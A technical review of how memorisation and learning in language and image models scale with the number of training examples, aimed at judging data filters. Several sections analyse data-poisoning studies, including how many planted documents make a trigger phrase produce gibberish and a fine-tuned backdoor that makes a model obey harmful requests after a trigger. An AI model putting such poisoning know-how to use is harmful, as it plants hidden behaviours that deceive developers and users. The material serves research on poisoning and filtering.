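Fill-in-the-middle training can lead to more or less memorization than ordinary training, depending on how memorization is measured. Over all the stretches they tested, von Arx and Dieudonné counted 3,279 extractions after ordinary training and 2,230 after fill-in-the-middle training. On a looser measure, which scores how much the model's own continuation overlaps with the original, the fill-in-the-middle model scored slightly higher, at 0.198 against 0.190.

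The strict rule can also produce a bend by itself, because it multiplies 32 probabilities. The table shows this effect for a model that gives every token in the stretch the same probability.

| Probability of each token | Probability of 32 tokens | Counts as extracted |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00000002% | No |
| 70% | 0.001% | No |
| 80% | 0.08% | No |
| 81% | 0.12% | Yes |
| 90% | 3.4% | Yes |

The probability a model assigns to each correct token can rise from 50% to 80%, a large gain in memorization, without changing the score. At 81%, the stretch crosses the threshold. In practice the curve bends less sharply, because some passages cross the threshold earlier than others. Longer stretches require a higher probability, about 87% per token for 50 tokens. Consistent with this, Von Arx and Dieudonné found that the fill-in-the-middle model needed more copies to overtake the ordinary model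 on longer stretches.

Both models also recalled the beginnings of passages much better than stretches chosen at random. Like Wei and colleagues, von Arx and Dieudonné trained a single model for each condition, so the exact point where the curves cross could change with another seed.

### Reciting a text and knowing a fact

All of the tests so far measure whether a model can recite a text or recognize its exact wording. A developer who filters a subject cares whether the model can use a fact in a new setting, for instance to answer a question that appears nowhere in the corpus. A model may continue a biography word for word but fail to say where the person was born, or it may answer correctly without being able to reproduce any document that taught it the answer.

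Wei and colleagues tested the difference by varying how much of an invented biography the prompt contained. When the prompt had everything except one fact, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens supplied the missing fact almost every time if the training data had 16 copies of the biography. Accuracy fell significantly when the prompt had only the person's name. For example, the model could write out the identification code after the rest of the biography, but after the name alone it continued with a general remark. Email addresses were an exception, and the model reproduced them well with every kind of prompt.

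Wei and colleagues found a more extreme result with WinoGrande, a test in which the model decides which of two people or things a sentence refers to. They planted some of its questions in a multiple-choice format, then tested the models on the same questions with the answer filled into the sentence. The more copies a question had, the worse the models did on it. The models also did worse on the twin of a planted question, in which a small change flips the answer, than on questions they had never seen. They seem to have learned a string of words from the copies that interfered with choosing the right answer.

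#### Many wordings of the same fact

Training on paraphrases models a filter's residual more closely than training on exact copies. Wei and colleagues trained two more models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens. They replaced the copies of each invented biography with the same number of paraphrases and used a program to check that every paraphrase still contained all the facts.

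When the prompt contained everything but one fact, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases chose the right answer 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the model trained on exact copies. When the prompt contained only the name, the paraphrase model did better at high counts. Varied wording seems to have made the facts easier to retrieve from a new kind of prompt, but the exact text somewhat harder to recall. The paraphrase model's advantage appeared only at 8 billion parameters, and only when the model chose among given answers. The smaller paraphrase model couldn't write out the facts at all.

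Wei and colleagues also planted paraphrased MMLU questions, but the models answered the original questions no better than by guessing. They suspect that a handful of test questions is too little to generalize from. The models may also have been too weak for the test. On all of MMLU, the standard models trained on 100 billion tokens scored 24.9% and 28.0%, where chance is 25%. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens scored 53.9%, but there is no paraphrase run of that size.

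*FictionalQA* (2025) continued training Meta's Llama models on documents about invented events. No base corpus can contain these events, so the original models serve as a clean control. Training on the documents lowered the loss on questions about them, even though the questions were never in the training text, while training on ordinary web text alone didn't. The models had therefore learned something they could use outside the documents. They got no better at real trivia questions, so the gain was specific to the invented facts.

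A model can score above chance without knowing anything about the events. Before any training on the documents, the study's weakest model got about 25% right on questions with four options, as expected from guessing, but about 15% on questions with ten options, where guessing gives 10%. Some of the wrong options must have been easy to rule out.

### Counting the documents behind a fact

Another way to study knowledge is to count the documents that support facts already present in a natural corpus. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) did this for trivia questions in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. They used software to mark the people, places and things mentioned in each document, in corpora of hundreds of gigabytes. They counted a document as relevant to a question if it mentions both the question's main subject and its answer. For "In what city was the poet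 Dante born?", the relevant documents are those that mention both Dante and Florence.

The accuracy of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% on questions with about 10 relevant documents to above 55% on those with about 10,000, or roughly 10 points for every tenfold increase. People answering a similar set of questions were most accurate on those with the fewest relevant documents, which is evidence against the explanation that rare facts are simply harder.

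The counts are noisy. Kandpal and colleagues read 300 of the documents counted as relevant and found that one-third contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some of it. The number of documents that teach a fact may therefore be a third of the count or less. The count also misses documents that state the fact without naming both parts.

#### Training again without the documents

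To test whether relevant documents cause a model to answer accurately, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on the web corpus C4. They then picked 100 questions from each range of relevant document counts, deleted every relevant document for these questions, and retrained the model. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but barely changed on those with few, because the original model already did poorly on them.

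The deletion removed about 30% of C4, so the second model also trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse in general. Kandpal and colleagues compared only the questions whose documents they had deleted, but some of the drop on these questions may still come from the model being worse overall. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) controls for this in an experiment on Persian text. One model was trained without 8.50% of the Persian tokens, chosen to remove the subjects of the test facts, and another without a random 7.79%. Accuracy in Persian fell in the first model but hardly changed in the second, where it was 47.2%, so the amount of text removed can't explain the fall.

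The Persian experiment also shows how hard it is to remove a fact completely. The researchers suspect that models learn facts from documents in which the subject and the answer appear in different sentences, so deleting single sentences leaves some of the evidence in place. The model can also carry over facts from English.

More recent experiments find a smaller role for the documents that state a fact than Kandpal and colleagues did. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, start from a checkpoint of a partly trained model, alter documents that match a set of questions in the next stretch of training data, and train on that stretch again. This takes much less compute than a full run, but the starting model may already have learned some of the facts from earlier data. They matched documents by word co-occurrence and by search methods, and concluded that neither fully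 accounts for what a model can do.

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (October 2026) describes a test in which researchers deleted every document annotated as supporting any of 50 facts and trained again. Accuracy on these facts fell by only 9 points. It fell further when they deleted the documents ranked most influential for the same facts by methods that trace a model's output back to its training data. Some of those documents teach the usual form of an answer, such as that a question about a birthplace calls for a city. Without them, accuracy on other facts of the same type also fell, by 8 to 15 points.

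The small fall has two possible explanations, with opposite implications for a filter. The annotators may have missed many documents that state the facts, and the model learned from this unintended residual. Or the model may have worked out plausible answers from general patterns, in which case even a perfect filter would have left most of the accuracy intact. A clean control would show which explanation is right, but building one from natural text requires the same annotations that are in doubt.

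#### One missed share, many doses

When a subject is made up of many facts, a filter that misses a given share of documents leaves a different dose of each fact. If a filter misses 1% of documents at random, about 100 remain for a fact stated in 10,000 documents. For a fact stated in 50, half a document remains on average, and there is about a 61% chance that none do.

If the slope that Kandpal and colleagues found for BLOOM held after filtering, accuracy on questions about the common fact would fall from 55% to about 35%, still higher than for a fact with 10 documents. The model probably couldn't answer questions about the rare fact with or without the filter. A quiz on well-known parts of a subject can therefore show a much larger effect from the text the filter missed than a quiz on obscure parts, even with the same filter and model.

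The mixture also affects the shape of the curve. Suppose a model had a perfect threshold and learned each fact only after seeing it in at least 20 documents. As the filter improved, rare facts would drop below 20 documents first, and common facts would follow only once the filter missed a much smaller share of documents. The average score on a quiz that covers both would then fall gradually over several tenfold cuts in the residual. So the curve for a whole subject can be smooth even if every fact in it has a threshold. An experimenter can only find out whether it does by scoring questions separately according to how many documents support them.

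## Experiments that report a minimum number of examples

If single facts have thresholds, they should be easiest to see in experiments that teach a model one thing. Two such studies report a minimum number of examples. One planted documents that make a language model react to a trigger phrase. The other counted how many pictures of a person or of an artist's work an image generator needs to imitate them.

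### Planting 100, 250 or 500 documents

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double that amount. For each of these eight combinations, they planted 100, 250 or 500 documents at random positions in the corpus and repeated every run with three seeds, for a total of 72 models. The documents were meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

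The trigger failed at every model size with 100 documents and worked at every size with 250 or 500. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the corpus for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest one. Each setting had three seeds, so chance is unlikely to explain such a regular pattern.

Whether the trigger counts as working depends on a cut-off. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 held-out texts with and without the trigger and measured the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, so text with a perplexity of 50 is as unpredictable as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens at every step. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was noticeably garbled above that level. In all the models with 250 or 500 poisoned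 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training.

Perplexity grows exponentially with loss, so the cut-off hides moderate effects. The table assumes that continuations without the trigger have a perplexity of 15.

| Rise in loss after the trigger | Rise in perplexity | Success? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | No |
| 1.0 | 26 | No |
| 1.5 | 52 | Yes |
| 2.0 | 96 | Yes |
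| 2.7 | 208 | Yes |

If the trigger raises a model's loss by 1.0, the model has clearly reacted, but the attack still counts as a failure. The result for 100 documents therefore shows only that the effect was below the cut-off, not that there was no effect. Souly and colleagues plot the curves for 100 documents but don't list the values.

### Between 100 and 250 documents

The doses on either side of the apparent minimum differ by a factor of 2.5, with no run between them. A smooth curve can easily cross the cut-off in that gap. For example, a power law with an exponent of 2 that reaches a rise of 200 at 250 documents gives a rise of 32 at 100 documents, which counts as a failure even though every document has some effect. Souly and colleagues did not fit a smooth curve to these runs, so they did not test this alternative.

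Measurements taken during training provide more doses. Because the planted documents are spread evenly, a model with 500 of them has seen about 100 after a fifth of training and 250 after half. Souly and colleagues plotted the rise in perplexity against the number of documents seen so far. The trigger began to work after a similar number in models of different sizes, and the pattern was more regular in larger models. For the runs with 500 documents, the ranges across seeds overlapped at all sizes. A threshold would explain why the trigger starts to work partway through training, but so would a steep smooth curve when the effect is measured by perplexity. A half-trained model also differs from a finished one in ways other than the number of planted documents it has seen.

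Souly and colleagues did fit smooth curves to some of their other experiments. In one, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. The response was the attack success rate, the share of triggered requests that the model obeyed. They then used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a formula that fits the data, and got

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

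where n is the total number of fine-tuning examples and β is the number of planted ones. The formula's average error was 0.7 percentage points. It gives these success rates:

| Planted examples | 1,000 examples in total | 100,000 examples in total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 19% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 49% |
| 30 | 80% | 76% |
| 50 | 86% | 85% |

This is an S-shaped curve with no flat stretch at the bottom. A 50% cut-off would give a minimum of about 17 planted examples for the smaller set and 20 for the larger one, which would look like a fixed number that hardly depends on the amount of clean data.

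However, the good fit is not evidence against a threshold. The search could only combine addition, multiplication, division, powers and logarithms, which favours smooth formulas over ones that stay exactly flat and then bend. Souly and colleagues also warn that many formulas give similar results over the range they tested, and that small changes to the data can change which formula the search finds.

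The minimum also depends on how developers train the model, so a minimum measured with one training setup may not hold for another. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000 examples, the number of planted examples needed to pass an 80% success rate rose from 20 to 90 as they lowered the learning-rate multiplier from 16 to 1.

### Counting pictures of faces and paintings

In *How Many Images Does It Take?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2025) looked for the "imitation threshold" of text-to-image models, the smallest number of training images of one person's face, or in one artist's style, from which a model can produce a recognizable imitation.

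They considered it too expensive to measure the threshold directly by training many models on different numbers of images, so they compared concepts within models that were already trained. Some celebrities have no pictures in the training data and others have hundreds of thousands, so each celebrity serves as a test of one image count. This works only if faces are about equally easy to learn. They followed the same steps for four sets of 400 concepts each (celebrities, politicians, classical artists and modern artists).

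1. They search the captions of the training images for the concept's name and retrieve up to 100,000 of the matching images.
2. A recognition model compares these with up to ten reference images and discards those that don't show the person or style. About 60% remain on average. They multiply the share that remains by the number of matching captions to get the image count.
3. They generate 1,000 images of the concept from five prompts. The imitation score is the average similarity between these images and the ten training images most like them.
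4. They sort the concepts by image count and run a change-point algorithm called PELT, which finds positions in a sequence where the average shifts. They take the first shift as the threshold.

The table gives the thresholds, in images.

| Training set | Model | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical artists | Modern artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M (400 million images) | Latent diffusion model | 626 | 449 | 416 | 412 |
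| LAION2B-en (2.3 billion) | Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 399 | 284 | 304 | 208 |
| LAION2B-en (2.3 billion) | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 371 | 302 | 302 | 212 |
| LAION-5B (5.85 billion) | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 617 | 385 | 330 | 292 |

### Change points on a smooth curve

A change-point algorithm describes a sequence as flat stretches separated by jumps, so it will find jumps even in a smooth curve. Suppose the image counts of 400 concepts are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 100,000, and the imitation score rises linearly with the logarithm of the count. If the algorithm may place one jump, the best fit puts it in the middle, at 316 images. With two jumps, the first is at 46 images, and with three it is at 18. If the counts run from 10 to 1,000,000 instead, the single jump moves to 3,162 images, although the relationship between images and score is the same. The reported threshold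 can therefore depend on which concepts the researchers chose and how many jumps the algorithm allows.

Verma and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a large jump, which they consider accurate for their data. For Stable Diffusion 1.1, the score is near 0 for celebrities with few pictures and reaches 0.5 for those with the most. An earlier version of the paper, *How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024), describes the scores as increasing with the number of images and lists several change points for its curves. It also uses isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never falls, but only to show the trend, not as an alternative to the jump. The later version leaves the behaviour of the score above the threshold to future work.

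The estimates are less precise than they look. For celebrities and Stable Diffusion 1.1, the table of thresholds in the later version gives 399 ± 3, but the plot of the same result gives 399 ± 85. Verma and colleagues repeated the estimate on 1,000 random subsets of the concepts and reported the standard error of the mean. If 85 is the standard deviation across subsets, the standard error is 85/√1,000 ≈ 2.7, which rounds to the 3 in the table. The standard error shrinks with more repetitions even though the data stay the same, so 85 is the better guide to how far off the threshold could be.

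The threshold for classical artists also moved from 112 images in the earlier version to 304 in the later one, both for Stable Diffusion 1.1. The earlier version concluded that models can't imitate concepts with fewer than 200 images, although five of its twelve thresholds were below 200.

Verma and colleagues also checked the threshold against human ratings. In the earlier version, 15 people rated how much generated images resembled 40 celebrities, half with image counts below the threshold and half above it. The ratings agreed with the threshold for 82.5% of the celebrities. An art expert's ratings of 20 styles agreed for 95%. But if recognizability rises smoothly, people will still rate the images as poor likenesses for most celebrities with few pictures and as good likenesses for most with many, so the agreement supports the rough location of the threshold but not the existence of a jump.

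The other check is stronger because the researchers controlled the number of training images themselves. In the later version, they trained models on new concepts with several image counts below and above the estimated threshold, and report that the results differed from their estimates by at most 10%. This makes it unlikely that the thresholds come only from differences between famous and obscure people. The check confirms how many images it takes for imitation to become recognizable, but there can be a definite number even if imitation improves smoothly as images are added.

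### Errors in the image counts

Counts of natural images can miss examples, just as a filter's estimate of its residual can. The actress Thandiwe Newton had 172 images under that name, well below the threshold, but her imitation score was 0.26. Celebrities with similar counts scored 0.01 and 0.04. Another 12,177 images had captions that spelled her first name "Thandie", so the true dose was about 72 times the measured one. Similar aliases explained most cases in which the model imitated a concept despite a low count.

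The caption method misses images whose captions don't name the person. In the earlier version, Verma and colleagues searched 100,000 random images for the faces of ten very popular celebrities. Abraham Lincoln appeared in 52, and only one of those had his name in the caption. Verma and colleagues treat the miss rate as small because the other 51 images are 0.051% of the sample, but the same rate across the whole training set amounts to about 1.2 million missed pictures of Lincoln, compared with about 71,000 that the caption method counted. Pictures without a name may teach a model little about what the name refers to, so the undercount may matter less than its size would imply. The sample is also too small to show how many pictures of obscure people the method missed, since someone with 400 pictures among 2.3 billion would appear in it only 0.02 times on average.

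Image quality also matters. Cacee Cobb had 706 images, more than the threshold, but the models imitated her poorly, and only six of the images showed her alone. Politicians had about twice as many single-person pictures as celebrities, which may be why their threshold was lower. Each threshold is an average over images that differ a lot in how much the models learn from them.

### Triggers and faces compared with a subject

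A reaction to a trigger is a single rule that only the planted documents teach and that clean text rarely contradicts. Knowledge of a subject such as virology consists of many facts, some of which a model can learn or infer from other text. The trigger results therefore show that a very small number of documents can teach a model something, but 100 documents on a subject may still raise the probability the model assigns to the facts they contain.

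A face is closer to a single fact, because the model learns to link a name to an appearance and the different pictures are like paraphrases. But the similarity score only measures whether the model reproduces that appearance. An image model might learn from 50 pictures that someone is an elderly man with a beard, but still not produce a recognizable picture of him. A language model with similarly partial knowledge of a pathogen could already rule out wrong answers to a test question.

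The thresholds in the table differ threefold across sets and models, and the evidence from aliases and group photos suggests further variation between concepts. With such variation, a test that covers many concepts would show a gradual rise even if every face had a sharp threshold, as with common and rare facts.

### Absolute count or share of the corpus

For triggers, the number of planted documents seemed to matter rather than their share of the corpus, whereas Wei and colleagues found that a larger corpus weakened memorization of Hubble's texts. Model size can't fully explain this disagreement, because the trigger results were also similar when the clean data was halved or doubled at a fixed model size.

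The two designs differ in other ways.

| | Souly and colleagues | Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model sizes trained on more than one corpus size | 600 million and 2 billion | 1 billion and 8 billion |
| Increase in clean data at a fixed size | 4 times | 5 times |
| Tokens per parameter in those runs | 10 to 40 | 12.5 to 500 |
| Average distance between exposures | 24 to 320 million tokens (250 documents) | 390 million to 2 billion tokens (256 copies) |
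| What the model learns | One reaction from many different documents | The wording and facts of individual texts |

One formula can describe both results. If the number of examples needed for a given effect grows as the corpus size raised to the power γ, then γ = 0 means that only the count matters and γ = 1 means that only the share does. At a fixed model size, Souly and colleagues found that the minimum was between 100 and 250 documents with both half and double the data. The minimum therefore grew by at most a factor of 2.5 while the corpus grew fourfold, so γ is at most ln 2.5/ln 4 = 0.66. If only the share mattered, the minimum would have grown fourfold, to more than 400 documents, and 250 documents would have failed with double the data.

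Hubble rules out γ = 0 for most of its material, but its planted counts are too far apart to give a precise value. If a corpus five times larger cancels a doubling of copies, γ is ln 2/ln 5 = 0.43. At that γ, a minimum of 120 documents with half the data would rise to 218 with double the data. Both minimums fall between 100 and 250, so a test at only 100, 250 and 500 documents would show no change. The pass or fail results of the two studies therefore don't contradict each other. But the plotted rises in perplexity were also similar for different amounts of clean data, which points to a smaller γ for triggers.

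Dilution may have had a weaker effect on triggers because the models had less time to forget between exposures. In the runs at a fixed model size with 250 planted documents, one arrived at least once every 320 million tokens on average. In Hubble's smaller corpus, even texts with 256 copies appeared less often than that.

Other experiments by Souly and colleagues fit this explanation. They resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model from a half-finished checkpoint and planted documents that make it switch from English to German after the trigger. Success depended on the number of planted documents the model had seen, even though their share varied from 0.1% to 5%. But these runs lasted only 300 steps, which left the model little time to forget. When the researchers continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, the reaction to the trigger slowly weakened.

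They also gave the same number of fully planted batches to checkpoints that had already trained on 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 clean batches. The trigger worked after about four planted batches at every checkpoint. Training on clean text first therefore made no visible difference, but training on it afterward weakened the effect.

The image thresholds also suggest that the number of examples matters more than their share of the dataset. LAION-5B has about 15 times as many images as LAION-400M, but the threshold for celebrities is 617 images for the model trained on the larger set and 626 for the one trained on the smaller. If only the share mattered, the threshold for the larger set would be about 15 times that for the smaller. This comparison is weak because the models differ in design as well as training data. In the earlier version of their paper, Verma and colleagues attributed a smaller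 difference between Stable Diffusion versions to the part of the model that processes the prompt.

To decide between the two views, an experimenter could train models of one size, for example 8 billion parameters, on 100 billion and 400 billion tokens. Each corpus would contain both trigger documents and Hubble's invented biographies, spread evenly over training, at counts that double from 16 to 1,024. If only the count matters, the curves for the two corpora should coincide. If only the share matters, the curve for the larger corpus should have the same shape but be shifted to four times as many copies, or two doublings. A shift of one doubling would mean γ = 0.5. Using both kinds of document in the same models would also show whether triggers resist dilution better than facts do.

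The experiment needs several seeds for each corpus and a response measured as loss, so that small effects at low counts are detectable. A much smaller first step would be to repeat the 600-million-parameter runs with 125, 150 and 200 planted documents, on half and on double the data, to see whether the minimum changes.

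## How test sensitivity and training seeds shape the fitted curve

If a test can't detect small gains in knowledge, a curve that rises from the first document will look flat at low doses and then seem to turn upward. Chance differences between training runs can also create false bends or hide real ones.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer trains a clean control and several models with known numbers of residual documents, then tests each of them on the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP. A model with no knowledge of the subject scores 25%. Suppose also that the true accuracy with D residual documents is higher by

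2 × log₁₀(1 + D/100) percentage points

This curve has no threshold. It is steepest at zero, where each document adds about 0.009 points. At high doses, each tenfold increase adds two points.

The standard error of an accuracy p on n questions is √(p(1−p)/n). At 25% on 1,273 questions, that is 1.21 points. For the difference between two models that guess independently, it is √2 × 1.21 = 1.72 points. By the usual 5% rule, a difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or 3.4 points. But if the true difference is exactly 3.4 points, noise will push the measured one below the line half of the time. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true difference must be larger by another 0.84 standard errors:

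detection limit = (1.96 + 0.84) × 1.72 = 4.8 points

The next table gives the chance of a significant difference from the clean control at each dose.

| Residual documents | True accuracy | Chance of a significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 5% |
| 100 | 25.6% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 27.1% | 23% |
| 10,000 | 29.0% | 65% |
| 25,000 | 29.8% | 80% |
| 100,000 | 31.0% | 94% |

At 1,000 documents the model has already gained a third of what it will gain at 100,000, but the true gain doesn't reach the detection limit until about 25,000 documents. A developer who tested 100, 1,000 and 100,000 documents would usually find the first two scores indistinguishable from the clean control's and the third well above it, and could easily infer a threshold somewhere between 1,000 and 100,000 documents. Where the threshold appears also depends on chance, since about one experiment in three would detect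 no gain at 10,000 documents either.

O'Brien and colleagues compared four filter strengths with a cloze test of 1,076 questions, which by the same arithmetic has a detection limit of about 5.2 points. From no filter to the strictest one, the score fell in steps of 6.9, 3.7 and 1.3 points, or 3.4, 1.9 and 0.7 standard errors if the models' errors are independent. Only the step from no filter to the extra-weak filter is clearly larger than the noise. The apparent floor at the strict end may be real, or the scores may still be falling by amounts too small for the test to detect.

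### More sensitive tests

The developer in the example can lower the detection limit in several ways. The table converts each resulting limit into points on the original quiz, so the same curve gives the residual level at which the developer would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect.

| Test | Smallest detectable rise | Residual documents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,273 four-option questions | 4.8 points | 25,000 |
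| Four times as many questions | 2.4 | 1,500 |
| Paired answers, both models guess independently | 4.8 | 25,000 |
| Paired answers, correlation of 0.5 | 3.4 | 4,900 |
| Continuous score instead of right or wrong | 3.3 | 4,400 |
| Continuous score, paired, correlation of 0.9 | 1.0 | 230 |
| Free-text answers, no guessing | 0.5 | 70 |
| Free-text answers, 1% of wrong ones marked right | 1.1 | 250 |

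The detection limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions. Detecting the 0.6-point gain at 100 documents would take about 81,000 questions, far too many for a subject where experts have to write and check each one.

#### Pairing the answers

Pairing means comparing two models question by question rather than by total score. If some questions are easy for every model and others are hard, that variation cancels out. The variance of the difference between the two models' scores is multiplied by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their right and wrong answers.

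The correlation can be estimated from repeated training runs. For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), Madaan, Singh and colleagues trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on the same 210 billion tokens in the same order, so the models differed only in their initial weights. If the models' answers were independent, their scores would have a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/n). The table compares this with the standard deviation the researchers measured at the end of training.

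| Test | Questions | Mean accuracy | Spread if independent | Measured spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval (20% by chance) | 2,546 | 23.4% | 0.84 points | 0.93 points |
| MMLU, answer by letter | 14,042 | 25.9% | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,165 | 39.7% | 1.43 | 0.87 |
| MMLU, cloze | 14,042 | 37.5% | 0.41 | 0.12 |

Pairing would cut the standard error of a difference by about 40% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and by about 70% on the cloze version of MMLU. The models scored above chance on these two tests, and much of the noise was common to all ten models. Pairing would have gained nothing on the other two tests, where the models scored near chance and their scores varied at least as much as independent guessing would produce.

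Weak models don't always guess independently, though. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained 45 new models so that each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, had ten runs with different seeds. They measured agreement by Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for identical answers. On two science quizzes, κ between seeds was about 0.7 early in training, when the models were only starting to give non-random answers, and about 0.5 by the end. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the models were all choosing the same wrong default early on. Two models without the biology knowledge could agree on the biology questions for a similar reason, for instance if both tend to pick long answers.

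#### Continuous scores

A right-or-wrong grade discards most of the information in a model's probabilities. A developer can instead use the margin, which is the right option's score minus the average score of the other three. If the scores vary normally and independently, and knowledge raises the right option's score, then the margin is as sensitive to small shifts as right-or-wrong grades on about 2.1 times as many questions.

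Pairing helps a continuous score more because the margin on each question depends heavily on the question's wording, which is the same for both models. The correlation of 0.9 in the table is an assumption, and an experimenter would have to measure the actual value.

Madaan and colleagues recommend continuous scores because they have a higher signal-to-noise ratio than accuracy, 382 against 46 on ARC-Challenge. But this ratio is the average score divided by its standard deviation, so even a score at chance can have a high ratio. On MMLU with letter answers, where the models scored near chance, the continuous ratio is 348. For a filtering experiment, the relevant measure is how many standard deviations a score lies above chance. If a model without any knowledge gives the right option a probability of 0.25, the continuous score on ARC-Challenge is 26 standard deviations above chance and accuracy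 is 17. On cloze MMLU, accuracy does better, at 101 against 50. Continuous scores are often more sensitive, but not always, so it is worth comparing the two on a few trial models.

#### Free-text answers

If a model knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses the rest, its four-option accuracy is 25% + 75% × k, so a rise of 4.8 points means it knows 6.4% of the answers. When the model has to write the answer itself, guessing almost never works, so a clean control would get almost none right. Six right answers against none is a significant difference (p = 0.03). A model that knows about 0.6% of the answers has an 80% chance of getting at least six right, and on the invented curve a model reaches that level at about 70 documents.

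The gain from free text depends on careful grading. If the judge marks 1% of wrong answers as right, both models get about 13 undeserved points, and the developer needs about 250 documents to detect a difference. Free text also misses partial knowledge, which the cloze test can miss too. Small models may be unable to write usable answers, so Rathi and Radford used this kind of test only on their largest models.

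### Jumps that come from the scoring rule

A strict scoring rule can create a bend even with unlimited questions, as in the test on 32-token stretches of planted passages. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made this argument about model size. Researchers had reported that some abilities were absent in small models and appeared abruptly in large ones, and they called these abilities emergent. Schaeffer and colleagues start from a loss per token that falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows:

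loss = (N/c)^α, with α below zero

The probability of getting one token right is e^(−loss). If a task requires L tokens to be right, and the chances are independent, the accuracy is

accuracy = (e^(−loss))^L = e^(−L × loss)

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the chances are not really independent, but the formula reproduces the general pattern of the published jumps.

The same formula works with the residual in place of N. If four doses, each ten times the last, give losses of 1.00, 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25 on five-token answers, the loss falls by the same amount at every step, but the accuracies are 0.7%, 2.4%, 8.2% and 28.7%. On a 100-question test, the model would probably get no more than two or three right at each of the two lowest doses, and the curve would seem to start rising only above them.

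Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on arithmetic with models from the GPT-3 family. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped as model size increased, but a score that counted how many digits were wrong improved smoothly on the same outputs. With more test problems, even the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, two scoring rules accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. One requires an exact match with the target text, and the other gives one point if the right option has the highest probability. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, the squared error of the probabilities. Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps in image networks by choosing a harsh enough score.

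Exact-match scoring flattens the bottom of the whole dose-response curve. Multiple-choice scoring distorts the curve less. The grade on a single question jumps, but questions flip at different doses, so the average rises gradually. In the model with normally distributed scores, accuracy rises in proportion to any small shift in those scores. A flat stretch in results on WMDP, which is multiple choice, is therefore more likely to come from too few questions than from the scoring rule.

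#### Replies to the argument

Several researchers have found jumps that remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models during training on MMLU and on C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark. Accuracy, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score all improved only after the pretraining loss fell below a certain value.

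A jump in scores may come from the question format. Madaan and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model that had to answer MMLU questions by letter, and its score jumped at around 800 billion tokens on both the discrete and the continuous measure. Their 7-billion-parameter models improved steadily from early on in the cloze version but stayed at chance in the letter version. The models apparently had the knowledge before they could match it to a letter. Wei and colleagues list eight models from several developers, with 1 to 1.8 billion parameters, that all scored between 23.8% and 26.4% on MMLU. A filtering experiment that used letter answers with models this small would produce a flat curve across all doses.

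*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) tracks several continuous properties of a small model, including word length and vocabulary, instead of using quizzes. These properties changed abruptly at the same time, which the researchers take as evidence of a real reorganization inside the model. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that a continuous metric doesn't settle whether such a change is real, because scores also have to be interpreted against baselines that are meaningful for the task.

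These replies make it plausible that learning can be abrupt as a model trains longer or grows larger. But none of them varies the amount of text on one subject while keeping the rest of training fixed, so they are only indirect evidence of a threshold in the residual. Schaeffer and colleagues give a reason to distrust a threshold found with a strict score or a small test, but they don't prove that the underlying curve is smooth.

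### Differences between training runs

A score can vary with the choice of test questions, the fine-tuning seed, and the pretraining seed. Most published error bars cover only one of these.

The random seed used in fine-tuning can change a model's score by several points. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports variances in accuracy over five seeds of 0.07 to 18.22 on two standard sets of language tasks, which correspond to standard deviations of 0.3 to 4.3 points. Rathi and Radford measured their quiz scores after fine-tuning, so those scores contain some of this noise.

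Extra fine-tuning seeds can't make up for a single pretraining run. With R pretraining runs per dose and F fine-tuning seeds for each, the standard error of the average score is

√((s_p² + s_f²/F) / R)

where s_p is the spread between pretraining runs and s_f the spread between fine-tuning seeds. If s_p is 0.8 points and s_f is 1.5, one pretraining run with three fine-tuning seeds gives a standard error of 1.2 points, and with any number of fine-tuning seeds it stays above 0.8. Three pretraining runs with one fine-tuning seed each give 1.0. Glarou and Jaggi used three fine-tuning seeds on one pretrained model, so their error bars leave out s_p entirely.

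#### How much pretraining runs differ

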